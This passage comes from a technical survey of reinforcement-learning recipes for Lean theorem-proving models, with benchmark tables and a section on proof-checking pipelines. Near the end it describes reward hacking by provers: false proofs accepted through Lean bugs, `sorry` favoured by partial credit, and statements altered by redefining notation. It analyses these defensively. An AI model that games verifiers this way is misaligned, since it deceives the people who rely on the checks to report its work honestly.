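For reinforcement learning, the team translated problems into Lean with models such as their own Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B. The reward r was again pass/fail. The algorithm came from Kimi k1.5, an earlier reasoning model by Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi. It starts from the same trade-off as GRPO with a KL penalty, which is to raise the average reward without moving far from the current model. Call the current model π₀, and let τ set the price of moving away from it. The distribution that makes the best trade-off is

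π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Compared with π₀, this makes every accepted output exp(1/τ) times more likely relative to every rejected one. Taking logarithms gives

r − τ log Z = τ log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Nobody can compute π* directly, so the trainer adjusts the model π until it roughly satisfies this equation. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides:

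(r − τ log Z − τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)))²

In practice, the average reward of the outputs sampled for that theorem replaces τ log Z. At the start of an update, π equals π₀ and the last term is zero, so the first step is proportional to

(r − average reward) · ∇ log π(y | x)

This is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. If a false proof is the only one accepted in its group, Kimina's training therefore boosts it much less, relative to other proofs, than GRPO would.

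During training, the model tended to stop following the format, which the team calls "format collapse". To counter this, they filtered out outputs that had no tactic blocks or whose blocks covered too little of the final code, and they randomly discarded some of the outputs with a negative weight. Discarding these outputs helped, perhaps because a failed output can be perfectly formatted, and making it less likely also makes its format less likely. It also moves the method partway back towards expert iteration, which discards all failed outputs.

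As training continued, the model's outputs grew longer and it solved more miniF2F problems with 32 attempts at each. Progress was less steady than in similar training on ordinary mathematics. The team also saw the model explore several approaches, revisit its reasoning, and organise its proofs with `have` statements. They take the simultaneous rise in output length and accuracy as evidence that longer reasoning improves proofs, but almost anything that increases steadily during training will rise along with accuracy. Showing that length matters would require repeating the training with a lower limit on output length.

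A later experiment rules out one other explanation for the longer outputs, GRPO's length bias, which can lengthen outputs without improving them. Numina and Kimi's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025) trained a 1.7B prover with a form of Dr. GRPO, which removes this bias, and its outputs still grew longer.

### Results by model size and number of attempts

The team released the 1.5B and 7B versions of Kimina-Prover Preview in April 2025 but did not release the 72B model's weights. The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems that the 7B and 72B models solved.

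| Attempts per problem | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| 8 | – | 65.2% |
| 32 | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 70.8% | 77.9% |
| 8,192 | – | 80.7% |

The 1.5B model did worse than both. According to *Kimina-Prover Preview*, nobody had previously shown that provers improve clearly with size. But the team trained the two smaller models on the large model's outputs, without reinforcement learning, so the models differ in training as well as size. A model ten times as large scored 0.4 points higher with one attempt and about seven points higher with 1,024.

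The team suggested that provers now benefit from size because they reason in ordinary language. Ren and colleagues' results partly test this, because they ran a 7B and a 671B model with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the larger model led by 4.0 points at one attempt, 5.8 at 32 and 3.3 at 8,192. With reasoning, it led by 3.3, 6.8 and 6.9 points at the same numbers of attempts. The larger model therefore did better even without reasoning, but its lead narrowed between 32 and 8,192 attempts unless the models reasoned first.

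Good results on miniF2F didn't carry over to every subject. Ren and colleagues report that Kimina-Prover Preview solved seven of the 100 combinatorics competition problems in CombiBench, with 16 attempts at each problem, and that their own 671B model solved 12.

### Kimina-Prover-72B

On 10 July 2025, the teams released the weights of a successor, Kimina-Prover-72B, trained from the same base model. It solved 84.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts, according to their model card, compared with 68.9% for the Preview.

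*Kimina-Prover* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) also presents a search for hard theorems that applies reinforcement learning at test time, while the system is working on the theorem. The search can reuse lemmas it has proved, so an attempt that fails to prove the theorem can still help a later one. The 84.0% was measured with 32 sampled proofs and without this search, so the 15-point gain over the Preview reflects a better-trained model.

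The successor can also correct its errors. When a proof fails, the model receives its earlier output with Lean's messages and tries again. Numina and Kimi measured how much this correction helps the 1.7B model, which they had fine-tuned on data from Kimina-Prover-72B. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems the model solved with 32 attempts, before and after two days of reinforcement learning on eight H100 GPUs.

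| 1.7B model | 32 attempts | With one correction of each failed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 77.9% |

Correcting failed proofs let the model solve six more problems before reinforcement learning and four more after it. This comparison favours correction because the model gets a second try at each failed proof, which can nearly double the number of outputs on a hard problem. Comparing 32 attempts plus corrections with 64 fresh attempts would be fairer. Reinforcement learning let the model solve eight more problems without correction and six more with it. The benefit of correction did not grow, even though half of the reinforcement learning examples trained the model to repair a failed proof.

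These small models also complicate the earlier claim about size. AI-MO's *Kimina Prover* (2025), Numina's collection on Hugging Face, includes a 0.6B-parameter model that was also distilled. With 32 attempts, it solved 68.85% of the problems, the same share as the 72B Preview four months earlier. At least on this benchmark, learning from a better teacher made up for being more than a hundred times smaller. The 1.7B model started from Qwen3, a newer base than the Preview's, which may also have helped.

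### Stricter rules for the format

In the small models' training, an output with a missing thinking part or misplaced code earned 0 even if Lean accepted the proof. If the model writes eight outputs with valid proofs for a theorem and one breaks the format, the average reward is 0.875, so each well-formed output gets a weight of 0.125 and the malformed one gets −0.875. The negative weight makes the model less likely to write the malformed output's proof again, even though the proof is correct.

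The full Kimina-Prover system set more conditions for the reward. The thinking part of an output needed enough tactic blocks, with enough lines that weren't comments, and those tactics had to match the final code closely enough. The system also rejected outputs with repetitive lines of reasoning, limited the share of comments, and penalised needless length. These rules make it harder to fill the thinking part with low-effort text, but like the 60% rule, they measure the form of the reasoning and not its quality.

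They also didn't stop the model from repeating itself. In Bailey's *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* (2025), the user Fred Rajasekaran described asking the online demo to prove that

(1/2π) ∫ √(4 − x²) dx = 1, with x running from −2 to 2.

By page nine of its output, the model had found a suitable substitution, x = 2 sin θ. When it turned to the calculation in Lean, it got stuck in a loop for about 60 more pages and never tried the substitution in Lean. Bolton Bailey, a member of the Kimina team, replied that he had noticed such loops too and thought they were a general problem with language models. On a second run, the model got further with the substitution but still didn't produce an error-free proof.

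### Is long reasoning worth its tokens?

A prover that reasons first writes far more text per attempt, so it uses more computation than a non-reasoning prover given the same number of attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 offers the best available comparison because Ren and colleagues report results and average output lengths for the same model with and without reasoning. On the miniF2F test problems, the 671B model averaged 762 tokens per attempt without reasoning and 6,752 with it. This table shows the approximate tokens per problem, calculated by multiplying these averages by the number of attempts.

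| Attempts | Tokens, without reasoning | Solved | Tokens, with reasoning | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 59.5% | 6,750 | 61.9% |
| 32 | 24,000 | 73.8% | 216,000 | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 780,000 | 76.7% | 6.9 million | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 6.2 million | 78.3% | 55 million | 88.9% |

Reasoning always gives better results at the same number of attempts, and its lead grows from 2.4 points at one attempt to 10.6 at 8,192. The results are different when the number of tokens is the same.

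With a very small token budget, writing several proofs without reasoning works better than writing one with it. DeepSeek's model can write almost nine proofs without reasoning in the tokens it uses for one attempt with reasoning, which solves 61.9% of problems. Ren and colleagues don't give a result for eight or nine attempts without reasoning. But each extra attempt adds less to pass@k, on average, than the one before, so the result at eight must lie on or above a straight line between the results at 1 and 32, which puts it at 62.7% or more. The true figure is probably higher. Kimina-Prover Preview made about three quarters of its gain between 1 and 32 attempts in the first eight, and if DeepSeek's model did the same, it would solve about 70%.

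With larger token budgets, the model does clearly better with reasoning. It solved 82.4% of problems in 32 attempts with reasoning, which use as many tokens as about 284 attempts without it. Without reasoning, it solved only 76.7% even with 1,024 attempts, so reasoning adds at least 5.7 points for the same number of tokens, compared with 8.6 for the same number of attempts. Even 8,192 attempts without reasoning, which use 29 times as many tokens as the 32 with it, solved only 78.3%. The model solved 8.3 points more than that in 1,024 attempts with reasoning, which use a similar number of tokens to the 8,192 without it.

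Reasoning helped the 7B model less, but still saved a great deal of computation. With reasoning, the model solved 75.6% of problems in 32 attempts, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. Without it, the model solved 73.2% with about 450,000 tokens per problem, and nearly caught up at 75.0% with 8,192 attempts, or 3.6 million tokens.

On ProofNet's undergraduate problems, most of the advantage disappears. Ren and colleagues give output lengths only for miniF2F, but if the lengths are similar on ProofNet, 128 attempts with reasoning produce slightly more output than 1,024 without it. The table compares the two modes at equal numbers of attempts and at roughly equal total output.

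| ProofNet test problems solved | 7B | 671B |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, 128 attempts | 23.1% | 27.2% |
| Without reasoning, 1,024 attempts | 24.7% | 31.2% |
| With reasoning, 128 attempts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Reasoning before the proof raises the 671B model's score by 6.4 points with the same number of attempts, but by only 2.4 points with similar compute. For the 7B model, the gain falls from 2.3 points to 0.7, or about one problem out of 186.

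Lean has to check every attempt, so 284 quick proofs also need nearly nine times as many checks as 32 reasoned ones. At Goedel-Prover's ten CPU-seconds per proof, checking takes 47 CPU-minutes per problem instead of five. However, each token in a long text usually takes more computation than a token in a short one, because the model has more earlier text to process.

The larger uncertainty is that the two modes were trained differently. Ren and colleagues gave only the reasoning mode a cold start and reinforcement learning, and trained the mode without reasoning by expert iteration. Some of the gain may therefore come from reinforcement learning alone. Most of it probably doesn't, since reinforcement learning added 1.8 points at 32 attempts when Xin and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which writes short proofs. The mode without reasoning also wasn't entirely free of reasoning,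 because the 671B model often put brief explanatory comments into its code. The measured advantage could therefore be smaller than the full effect of reasoning.

Long reasoning also does little for a model that can't write Lean well. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons at length in ordinary language, but it solved fewer miniF2F test problems with thousands of independent attempts at each than DeepSeek's 671B model solved with a single attempt at each and no reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that general-purpose models often wrote code for Lean 3, the previous version of the language, and knew the right mathematical step but not the name of the theorem in Mathlib. Their Delta Prover therefore gave Gemini formatting rules, descriptions of useful tactics, and search results from Mathlib, in addition to Lean's error messages.

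The best reasoning length may also depend on whether the model can use Lean as it works. In Bailey's thread, the user GasStationManager argued that very long reasoning suits a model that has to produce a correct proof in one attempt. If the model can check its work in Lean along the way, the user argued, long reasoning delays the feedback, and it may be better to write a short draft, see what fails and continue from there. The same user posted a proof of Rajasekaran's integral by Claude Opus 4, which had access to Lean and a search tool for Lean's library.

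## How do later recipes learn from compiler errors and partial credit?

A pass/fail reward discards most of what Lean reports about a failed proof. In Leanabell-Prover's training, Zhang and colleagues gave a syntax error and a timeout the same reward as a proof with one wrong line near the end. Lean's messages distinguish these cases, and they also give the location of each error and often the goal that remained open. This proof, for example, fails:

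```lean
theorem square_pos (x : ℝ) (h : x ≠ 0) : 0 < x ^ 2 := by
  linarith
```

Lean marks the second line and reports that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction. The tactic handles only linear arithmetic, so it can't use the fact that the square of a nonzero number is positive. Replacing `linarith` with `positivity` completes the proof. If the only signal is a reward of 0, training treats this nearly correct proof the same as a nonsensical one.

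*Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) sorted the error messages from a small Kimina prover's failed proofs. On miniF2F, three messages made up 52% of the errors: `linarith` failing to find a contradiction, an unknown name, and unsolved goals. On PutnamBench, five messages made up 55%. Li and colleagues argue that this repetition makes repair easier to learn than proving from scratch, because failed proofs of very different theorems often need the same kind of fix.

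Most recipes that use compiler error messages let the model read them and try again, but still reward only a finished proof. Rewarding parts of a proof is rarer and riskier.

### Goedel-Prover-V2

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained 8B and 32B models to revise their own proofs. The model reasons at length and writes a complete proof. If Lean rejects it, the model receives the failed attempt with Lean's messages and writes a new version. In the main tests, the model could revise twice, and all three versions had to fit within 40,000 tokens.

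Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on proofs generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They then collected corrections of failed proofs from the new models and from DeepSeek's 671B model, and fine-tuned on those too. Their 8B model later beat the 671B model on miniF2F, 84.6% to 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem, but it had been trained on the larger model's proofs.

In reinforcement learning, the model had to prove a theorem on half the inputs and correct a failed proof, given its error messages, on the other half. The reward for both tasks was pass/fail, so Lean's messages affected the prompt and not the reward. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation. The model wrote eight outputs per input, and training used only inputs with one to six successes. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a single success among eight has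 an advantage of 0.875, compared with 2.65 in ordinary GRPO. Lin and colleagues tried several variants of GRPO and found no significant differences between them.

They trained only the first round of correction. They also explored training on several rounds at once, but this was hard to engineer and remained immature. They considered letting the model call Lean while reasoning, but judged this too demanding for models of this size.

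### Easier and harder versions of a problem

Lin and colleagues generated easier and harder versions of existing problems to get more theorems that the model proves only some of the time. They call this method scaffolded data synthesis.

One method makes new training problems from failed proofs. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns an open goal and its hypotheses into a separate theorem. For example, if the prover gets stuck on the step 28a² − 10a + 1 = (5a − 1)² + 3a² while trying to prove that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, that equation becomes a training problem. A failed proof can leave a false goal, so the team also added the negation of every extracted statement.

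They negate the whole statement, including "for all". The paper's example is the false claim that every a equal to 4 is prime, which becomes

```lean
theorem fourIsPrimeNeg : ¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime := by sorry
```

DeepSeek-Prover V1's notation negated only the conclusion. When the whole statement is negated, one counterexample is enough for a disproof, so a = b = c = 1 disproves the faulty determinant problem from DeepSeek's paper.

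The other method creates new problems in ordinary language. Qwen3-32B first solves a problem informally. If the prover failed on that problem, Qwen3-32B then writes simpler problems based on the main steps of the solution. If the prover succeeded, Qwen3-32B writes at least ten harder variants. A translation model puts each new problem into Lean, and Qwen models judge whether the translation is faithful, whether the statement is true and whether it is too easy.

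The prompt for harder variants suggests changing numbers or replacing variables, either real ones with complex ones or a single variable with a more complicated expression. One suggestion turns "f(x) is never negative" into "f(x) + (1/x − a)² is never negative". The new inequality looks harder but follows from the old one in one line, because squares are never negative. STP's conjectures had similar padding. The filter drops a problem as too easy only if all four of Qwen's verdicts agree, so it probably lets many such variants through.

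Lin and colleagues also improved the translation. People checked a sample of the unsolved statements in the earlier Goedel collection and found that over 80% were mistranslated. If the sample was typical, most of the roughly 820,000 statements that the first Goedel-Prover never proved were faulty, not just difficult. The new translation model, which generates reasoning before each translation, produced acceptable versions of 228 out of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for Kimina's. The paper doesn't report a training run without the scaffolded problems, so their contribution to the final scores is unknown.

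### Averaging weights to restore variety

Late in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the models solved more problems with one attempt but fewer with 32. He, Fried and Welleck had measured a similar loss of variety with several hundred attempts. Lin and colleagues counter it by averaging the trained model with the base model, weight by weight:

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights and θ is the trained model's. With α = 0.8, a weight that is 2 in the base model and 3 in the trained one becomes 2.8. Averaging needs no further training. The team averaged the weights after each of the last two fine-tuning stages and again after reinforcement learning.

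Lin and colleagues tested values of α from 0.6 to 0.9 on models saved after 60, 80 and 90 steps of reinforcement learning. A larger share of the base model lowered the success rate for single attempts. For 32 attempts, an intermediate mixture worked best, and the benefit was larger when the model could correct its proofs. More reinforcement learning also helped most when the model could correct its proofs. At 32 attempts, results levelled off without correction but kept improving with it. They suggest that the earlier fine-tuning had contained too few good examples of correction.

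These tests stop at 32 attempts, so they don't show whether averaging also prevents the decline that He and colleagues found at larger budgets.

### How much reading the errors helps

The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved.

| Model | 32 attempts | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 84.6% | 86.5% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| 8B with correction | 86.7% | 87.4% | 89.3% | – |
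| 32B | 88.1% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| 32B with correction | 90.4% | 91.9% | 92.6% | – |

Correction adds about two percentage points at 32 attempts, but each attempt can produce up to three proofs, or 96 in all. Without correction, the 32B model solved 89.8% of problems with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128, so correction makes almost no difference to this model for the same number of proofs. Correction compares better when measured by tokens. An uncorrected attempt could use up to 30,000 tokens and a corrected one up to 40,000, so 32 attempts with correction have the same total token limit as about 43 without.

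Correction helped more on PutnamBench, where the problems are harder. Given 32 attempts per problem, the 32B model solved 43 of the 644 problems without correction and 57 with it. With correction and 184 attempts per problem, it solved 86.

Lin and colleagues then allowed up to five corrections per attempt and 128,000 tokens. The 32B model solved 92.7% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, or at most 192 proofs. Without correction, it had solved 91.0% with 256 proofs, about four fewer problems, so longer revision beat sampling more proofs. They also repeated the experiment without Lean's messages. The model could still see its failed proof and revise it as many times, but it did significantly worse. This control is the paper's best evidence that the content of the messages helps, not just the extra tries.

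Removing the model's reasoning from earlier rounds hurt performance slightly, but Li and colleagues remove it anyway, along with every earlier attempt except the one under repair, to keep the prompt short after many corrections. They trained a Kimina prover and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on pairs of failed and correct proofs of the same theorem, and Claude wrote the analysis that leads from the failed proof to the correct one. They then used expert iteration so that the provers also learned to fix errors introduced by their own repairs.

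At test time, Li and colleagues' system chooses between starting afresh and repairing any earlier attempt. A second model guides this choice, having been trained on comparisons that rank later attempts on a successful path above earlier ones, and a fresh start above a failed attempt that was never successfully repaired. They report the best PutnamBench results among published models of about 8B and 32B parameters with similar budgets. On the same benchmark, the original Kimina prover solved ten problems with 64 sampled attempts and still ten with 256.

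### Calling Lean in the middle of the reasoning

Goedel-Prover-V2 has to finish a proof before it receives any messages from Lean. *StepFun-Prover Preview* (Shang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to test drafts in Lean while they are still reasoning. The model reasons in ordinary language, then writes a draft proof between two special markers. The closing marker pauses generation while a program runs the draft in Lean and inserts the result into the text. The model then continues from there, and can test as many drafts as fit in its context window. It chooses when to end its reasoning and write the final proof.

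The output then contains both the model's text and Lean's messages, so developers have to decide which parts to train on. Shang and colleagues leave Lean's messages out of the loss during fine-tuning. The model still reads the messages, but training it to predict them might teach it to invent compiler output. The same principle applies to reinforcement learning, because a policy gradient adjusts the probability of the model's own choices and the model didn't choose Lean's words. However, the paper describes this masking only for fine-tuning, and its reinforcement learning formula doesn't include a mask.

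The reward is 1 if the final proof passes and 0 otherwise, regardless of the drafts. GRPO therefore makes the failed drafts in a successful output more likely, along with the successful repair. This is useful if the drafts exposed the problem, but it also reinforces pointless calls to Lean.

Shang and colleagues taught the model to use Lean in several steps. They collected about 8,000 examples of proving with Lean's feedback from Claude Sonnet 4, and proofs with reasoning from Kimina-Prover-72B. They removed the intermediate blocks of tactics from Kimina's reasoning because the final proof sometimes differed from them. A model trained on both sources combined the two styles poorly. The team used it to correct Kimina's failed outputs, then trained a fresh model on these corrections alone. After reinforcement learning, they collected successful outputs on problems that the model solved less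 than half the time, fine-tuned it on the outputs with thorough analysis of Lean's feedback, and ran reinforcement learning again.

The 32B model solved 70.0% of the miniF2F test problems with one output per problem, and the 7B model solved 66.0%. Kimina-Prover-72B solved 63.9% and DeepSeek's 671B model 61.9%, but Lean checked only one proof per output for those two models. The 32B model's score rose with its token limit, from 58.3% at 4,096 tokens to 66.5% at 8,192 and 70.0% at 20,480. Shang and colleagues don't report a version trained on the same problems without Lean calls, which would show how much of the gain comes from the calls.

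*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train provers that consult Lean as they reason. The better of the two provers solved 76.6% of miniF2F problems with 32 attempts at each.

### The open-weight provers of 2026

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* applies the same idea to a much larger model, with 560B parameters. Meituan trained the model for three tasks: translating problems into Lean, sketching a proof as a list of lemmas, and proving. In all three, the model can call checking tools and revise its work.

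The training data came from three methods, each using more compute than the last. The model first wrote several whole proofs of a statement. If all of them failed, it used Lean's feedback to revise the proof with the fewest errors. If that failed too, it wrote a sketch and proved the lemmas one by one. The team kept one example per problem, usually a shorter one with fewer tool calls, so that the model would learn to use Lean only when it needed to. They then alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning over several rounds.

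Reinforcement learning on a model this large has a numerical problem because the program that generates the outputs and the one that does the training compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. If the first gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.36, GRPO's ratio is 1.2, the usual clipping limit, before any training. LongCat's algorithm, HisPO, measures this discrepancy separately. It ignores tokens whose discrepancy is too large, and whole outputs whose average discrepancy is too large.

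The table shows LongCat's results with a budget of 32 per problem. For whole proofs with Lean calls, the budget is the number of parallel attempts multiplied by the average number of calls.

| Mode | miniF2F test | ProofNet test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 84.4% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Whole proof with Lean calls | 90.2% | 36.1% | 10.4% |
| Sketch and lemmas with Lean calls | 93.9% | 47.3% | 28.9% |

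Because the budget includes the calls, this is a fairer test of feedback than Goedel-Prover-V2's main results, and feedback still raises the scores considerably. Without Lean calls or sketches, LongCat did slightly worse on miniF2F than the 8B Goedel-Prover-V2. With a search that splits lemmas further, it solved 97.1% of miniF2F in 72 attempts and 41.5% of PutnamBench in 118. The team used the model's own translations in place of benchmark statements they judged unfaithful to the original problems, so comparisons with other provers are approximate. They also had to fix the reward during training after the model learned to exploit it.

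Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 for even longer work. The model went through further pre-training and fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, it has to prove or disprove a theorem, revising its answer in response to Lean's messages. In the other, it works in a folder of files, where it edits code, runs commands, gets the current goals and errors from Lean, and completes unfinished proofs. The reinforcement learning algorithm, CISPO, limits each token's weight in the update, whereas GRPO's clipping can remove a token from the update entirely.

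According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the model can read 256,000 tokens at once. A long attempt exceeds this many times over, so the model also has to learn to condense its history and carry on. One proof about the running time of a data structure took 2.7 million tokens and 22 such condensations. On PutnamBench, with eight attempts per problem, the number of problems solved rose with the token limit for each attempt:

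| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved (of 672) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

Mistral AI puts the cost at about $4 per problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), whose weights are closed, solved seven fewer problems at an estimated cost of $300 or more each. Mistral AI doesn't report results with either training setting removed or without feedback, so outsiders can't tell which part of the recipe produced this persistence.

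Special training may no longer be necessary for such results. In March 2026, the LongCat team concluded that general training doesn't readily produce skill in formal proving, since Gemini 3 Pro had solved only 1.2% of PutnamBench in 32 attempts. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported that an unmodified general-purpose model from Anthropic had solved 669 of the 672 problems. The system, EasyProver, gave this newer model access to Lean and let it delegate lemmas to copies of itself, using more than 300 copies on the hardest proofs. The model received Lean's feedback only while proving, not through prover training.

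### Rewards for single tactics

All these provers learn from a reward for the finished proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tested whether Lean's verdict on each tactic can improve on it. They split every proof into its tactics and score each one:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
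- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

They subtract the group's mean pass/fail reward from this score and add the result to GRPO's usual advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `have` or `nlinarith`, so it determines what kind of step follows.

Suppose again that Lean accepts 4 of 32 proofs, for a mean reward of 0.125. The first token of each tactic then gets:

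| Tactic | Pass/fail advantage | Tactic advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | 2.65 | 0.875 | 3.52 |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.38 | −0.175 | −0.55 |
| At or after the first error | −0.38 | −0.225 | −0.60 |

Even the sound steps of a failed proof get a larger penalty than under plain GRPO, though a slightly smaller one than the faulty steps. If all 32 proofs fail, the model learns nothing under plain GRPO. Here the tactic scores still apply, so each step before the first error gets a small penalty, and each step from the error onwards gets twice that.

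Kim and Yun trained two 7B provers on 10,000 examples from STP's data. One was STP's own model. The other was the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before its reinforcement learning, which they had first fine-tuned on 500,000 STP proofs.

| Model and reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP, before this training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
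| with pass/fail only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| with tactic scores added | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| with one penalty for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek, before this training | 54.9% | 57.2% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| with pass/fail only | 55.3% | 57.4% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| with tactic scores added | 56.3% | 57.8% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Across these eight comparisons, tactic scores beat the pass/fail reward by 0.9 points on average, or about two problems per benchmark. Many of the scores have a standard deviation of half a point or more, so no single difference is strong evidence, but tactic scores did better in seven comparisons and tied in the other. The method adds almost no computation, because Lean has to run on every proof anyway.

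The version with one penalty treats sound and faulty tactics in a failed proof alike, so it ignores Lean's feedback on individual tactics. It uses only the pass/fail result, with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On miniF2F it did about as well as the full method, so most of the gain there probably comes from the extra weight rather than the feedback. On ProofNet it scored about a point lower, so the feedback may help there.

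Spreading each tactic's score over all its tokens lowered STP's miniF2F result at 64 attempts from 59.2% to 57.8%. Training on tactic scores without the pass/fail reward gave 56.8%, about the same as no training.

### What partial credit can reward wrongly

Lean accepts any legal tactic, even one that brings the proof no closer to completion. Suppose the reward were 0.1 for every tactic without an error and 1 for a finished proof. A failed proof with twenty lines such as `have : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num` would score 2, more than a correct proof in two lines. Kim and Yun avoid this by making every score in a failed proof negative, so padding it brings no benefit. Proof length stayed stable during their training. In accepted proofs, however, a redundant tactic gets the same credit as an essential one.

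The first error can also appear after the actual mistake:

```lean
theorem zero_or_pos (n : Nat) : n = 0 ∨ 0 < n := by
  left
  omega
```

The tactic `left` requires the proof to show that n = 0, which is false for most n. Lean accepts this step because choosing a side is legal, and reports the error at `omega`, which can't prove the goal. Kim and Yun's rule therefore gives `left` the smaller penalty and `omega` the larger one, although `omega` alone would have proved the theorem.

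Their rule can also penalise good work that follows an error. They argue that everything after a failed step rests on an invalid beginning. This is true when each step depends on the last, but many Lean proofs consist of separate `have` statements, and a correct proof of one is still correct if the previous one failed. Even so, scoring later tactics on their own merits lowered STP's miniF2F results by 0.7 to 1 point, so the rule seems to help on balance.

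The placeholder `sorry` is a more serious problem. Kim and Yun count a tactic as sound if it doesn't appear in Lean's error log, and `sorry` produces only a warning. Unless their code handles `sorry` separately, a model that uses it to fill a difficult step gets −0.05 for that step, while a real attempt that fails gets −0.1 and also lowers the reward for every later tactic. The whole proof still fails as long as the final check rejects `sorry`. But on a theorem the model never proves, these small differences are the only training signal, and they favour skipping the difficult step.

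## What did each pipeline check before it gave a reward?

A prover can earn a reward for a proof that contains `sorry`, or any other gap, only if the check behind the reward misses it. The simplest check sends the proof to a REPL and reads Lean's messages. In May 2025, after Lean users found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had earned credit for false proofs, Rute (2025) listed four things that a safe check should establish in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*. The table lists six, because it counts `sorry` separately from other axioms and adds that the code must run without an error. For each one, it gives a tool that checks it and a case that the tool can miss.

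| Question | Tool | What the tool can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the code run without an error? | REPL messages | A theorem that Lean dropped without a message |
| Is the proof free of `sorry`? | REPL warnings | A `sorry` for which Lean printed no warning |
| Is the theorem in the environment? | Lewis's autograder | Axioms hidden by a bug in Lean's axiom search |
| Does it use only permitted axioms? | `#print axioms` | A theorem whose notation has changed meaning |
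| Does the kernel accept it on replay? | lean4checker | A theorem that is absent from the file |
| Is the statement the one that was set? | SafeVerify | False theorems in an imported file |
| | Comparator | An "answer" that only restates the question |

### Errors, warnings and missing theorems

A pipeline that reads REPL messages can reject a faulty proof only if Lean prints an error or a `sorry` warning. Lean 4.9 sometimes printed neither, even though it had not stored the theorem. This bug led to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false proofs.

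The command `#print axioms` fails with "unknown constant" if Lean has no theorem of the given name. A script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would miss this failure. The script has to confirm that the command found the theorem and that the output lists no axioms beyond the standard three.

The command also had a bug in Lean 4.19 that could make it report no axioms for a theorem whose proof was `sorry`. Thomas Zhu found the bug while testing proofs by Ren and colleagues' model. Lean still printed an error for the theorem, so a pipeline that also checked for errors would have rejected it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

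Mathlib had no test for missing theorems. Yury Kudryashov told Rute that the library relied on Lean's warning to catch `sorry` and on human reviewers to reject new axioms. If Lean silently dropped a theorem, people would notice when they tried to use it. Training pipelines lack the last two safeguards, because nobody reviews millions of generated proofs and later proofs rarely cite them.

### Replaying the proof

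When Lean compiles a file, it saves the theorems and their proofs to disk. lean4checker reads them back and runs them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that entered the environment without passing the kernel, for instance because the code switched on `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's check.

However, lean4checker doesn't check whether the file contains the intended theorem. If Lean dropped the theorem, lean4checker has no proof of it to replay, so it doesn't reject the file. Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent Lean checker, pointed out that even an empty file would pass.

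Replay also needs a finished proof. Provers that work one tactic at a time send the REPL proofs that still contain holes. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, explained in the Zulip Chat Archive that the kernel would reject these, so the REPL couldn't simply send every step to the kernel. Matěj Kripner suggested filling the remaining holes with `sorry` first, as people do when they write proofs by hand.

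### Comparing the statement

A proof can pass all these checks and still prove the wrong theorem. This example is adapted from Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*:

```lean
local instance timesAsPlus : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem one_add_zero : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication, so the theorem states that 1 × 0 = 0, though Lean still displays it as 1 + 0 = 0. According to Rute, Lean's ordinary build command, lean4checker and `#print axioms` all accept such a file. The redefinition has to come before the theorem statement, so only a prover that may add its own lemmas and definitions there can use this trick.

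To catch a changed statement, a tool needs a trusted copy of the original. *SafeVerify*, written by the forum user GasStationManager, takes two compiled files: a target that states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and a submission that supplies the real proof. It replays both files through the kernel, then checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and statement, and that the submission uses only the three standard axioms. When another user redefined the square root symbol to "prove" that √2 = 2, SafeVerify rejected the file because the underlying statements differed.

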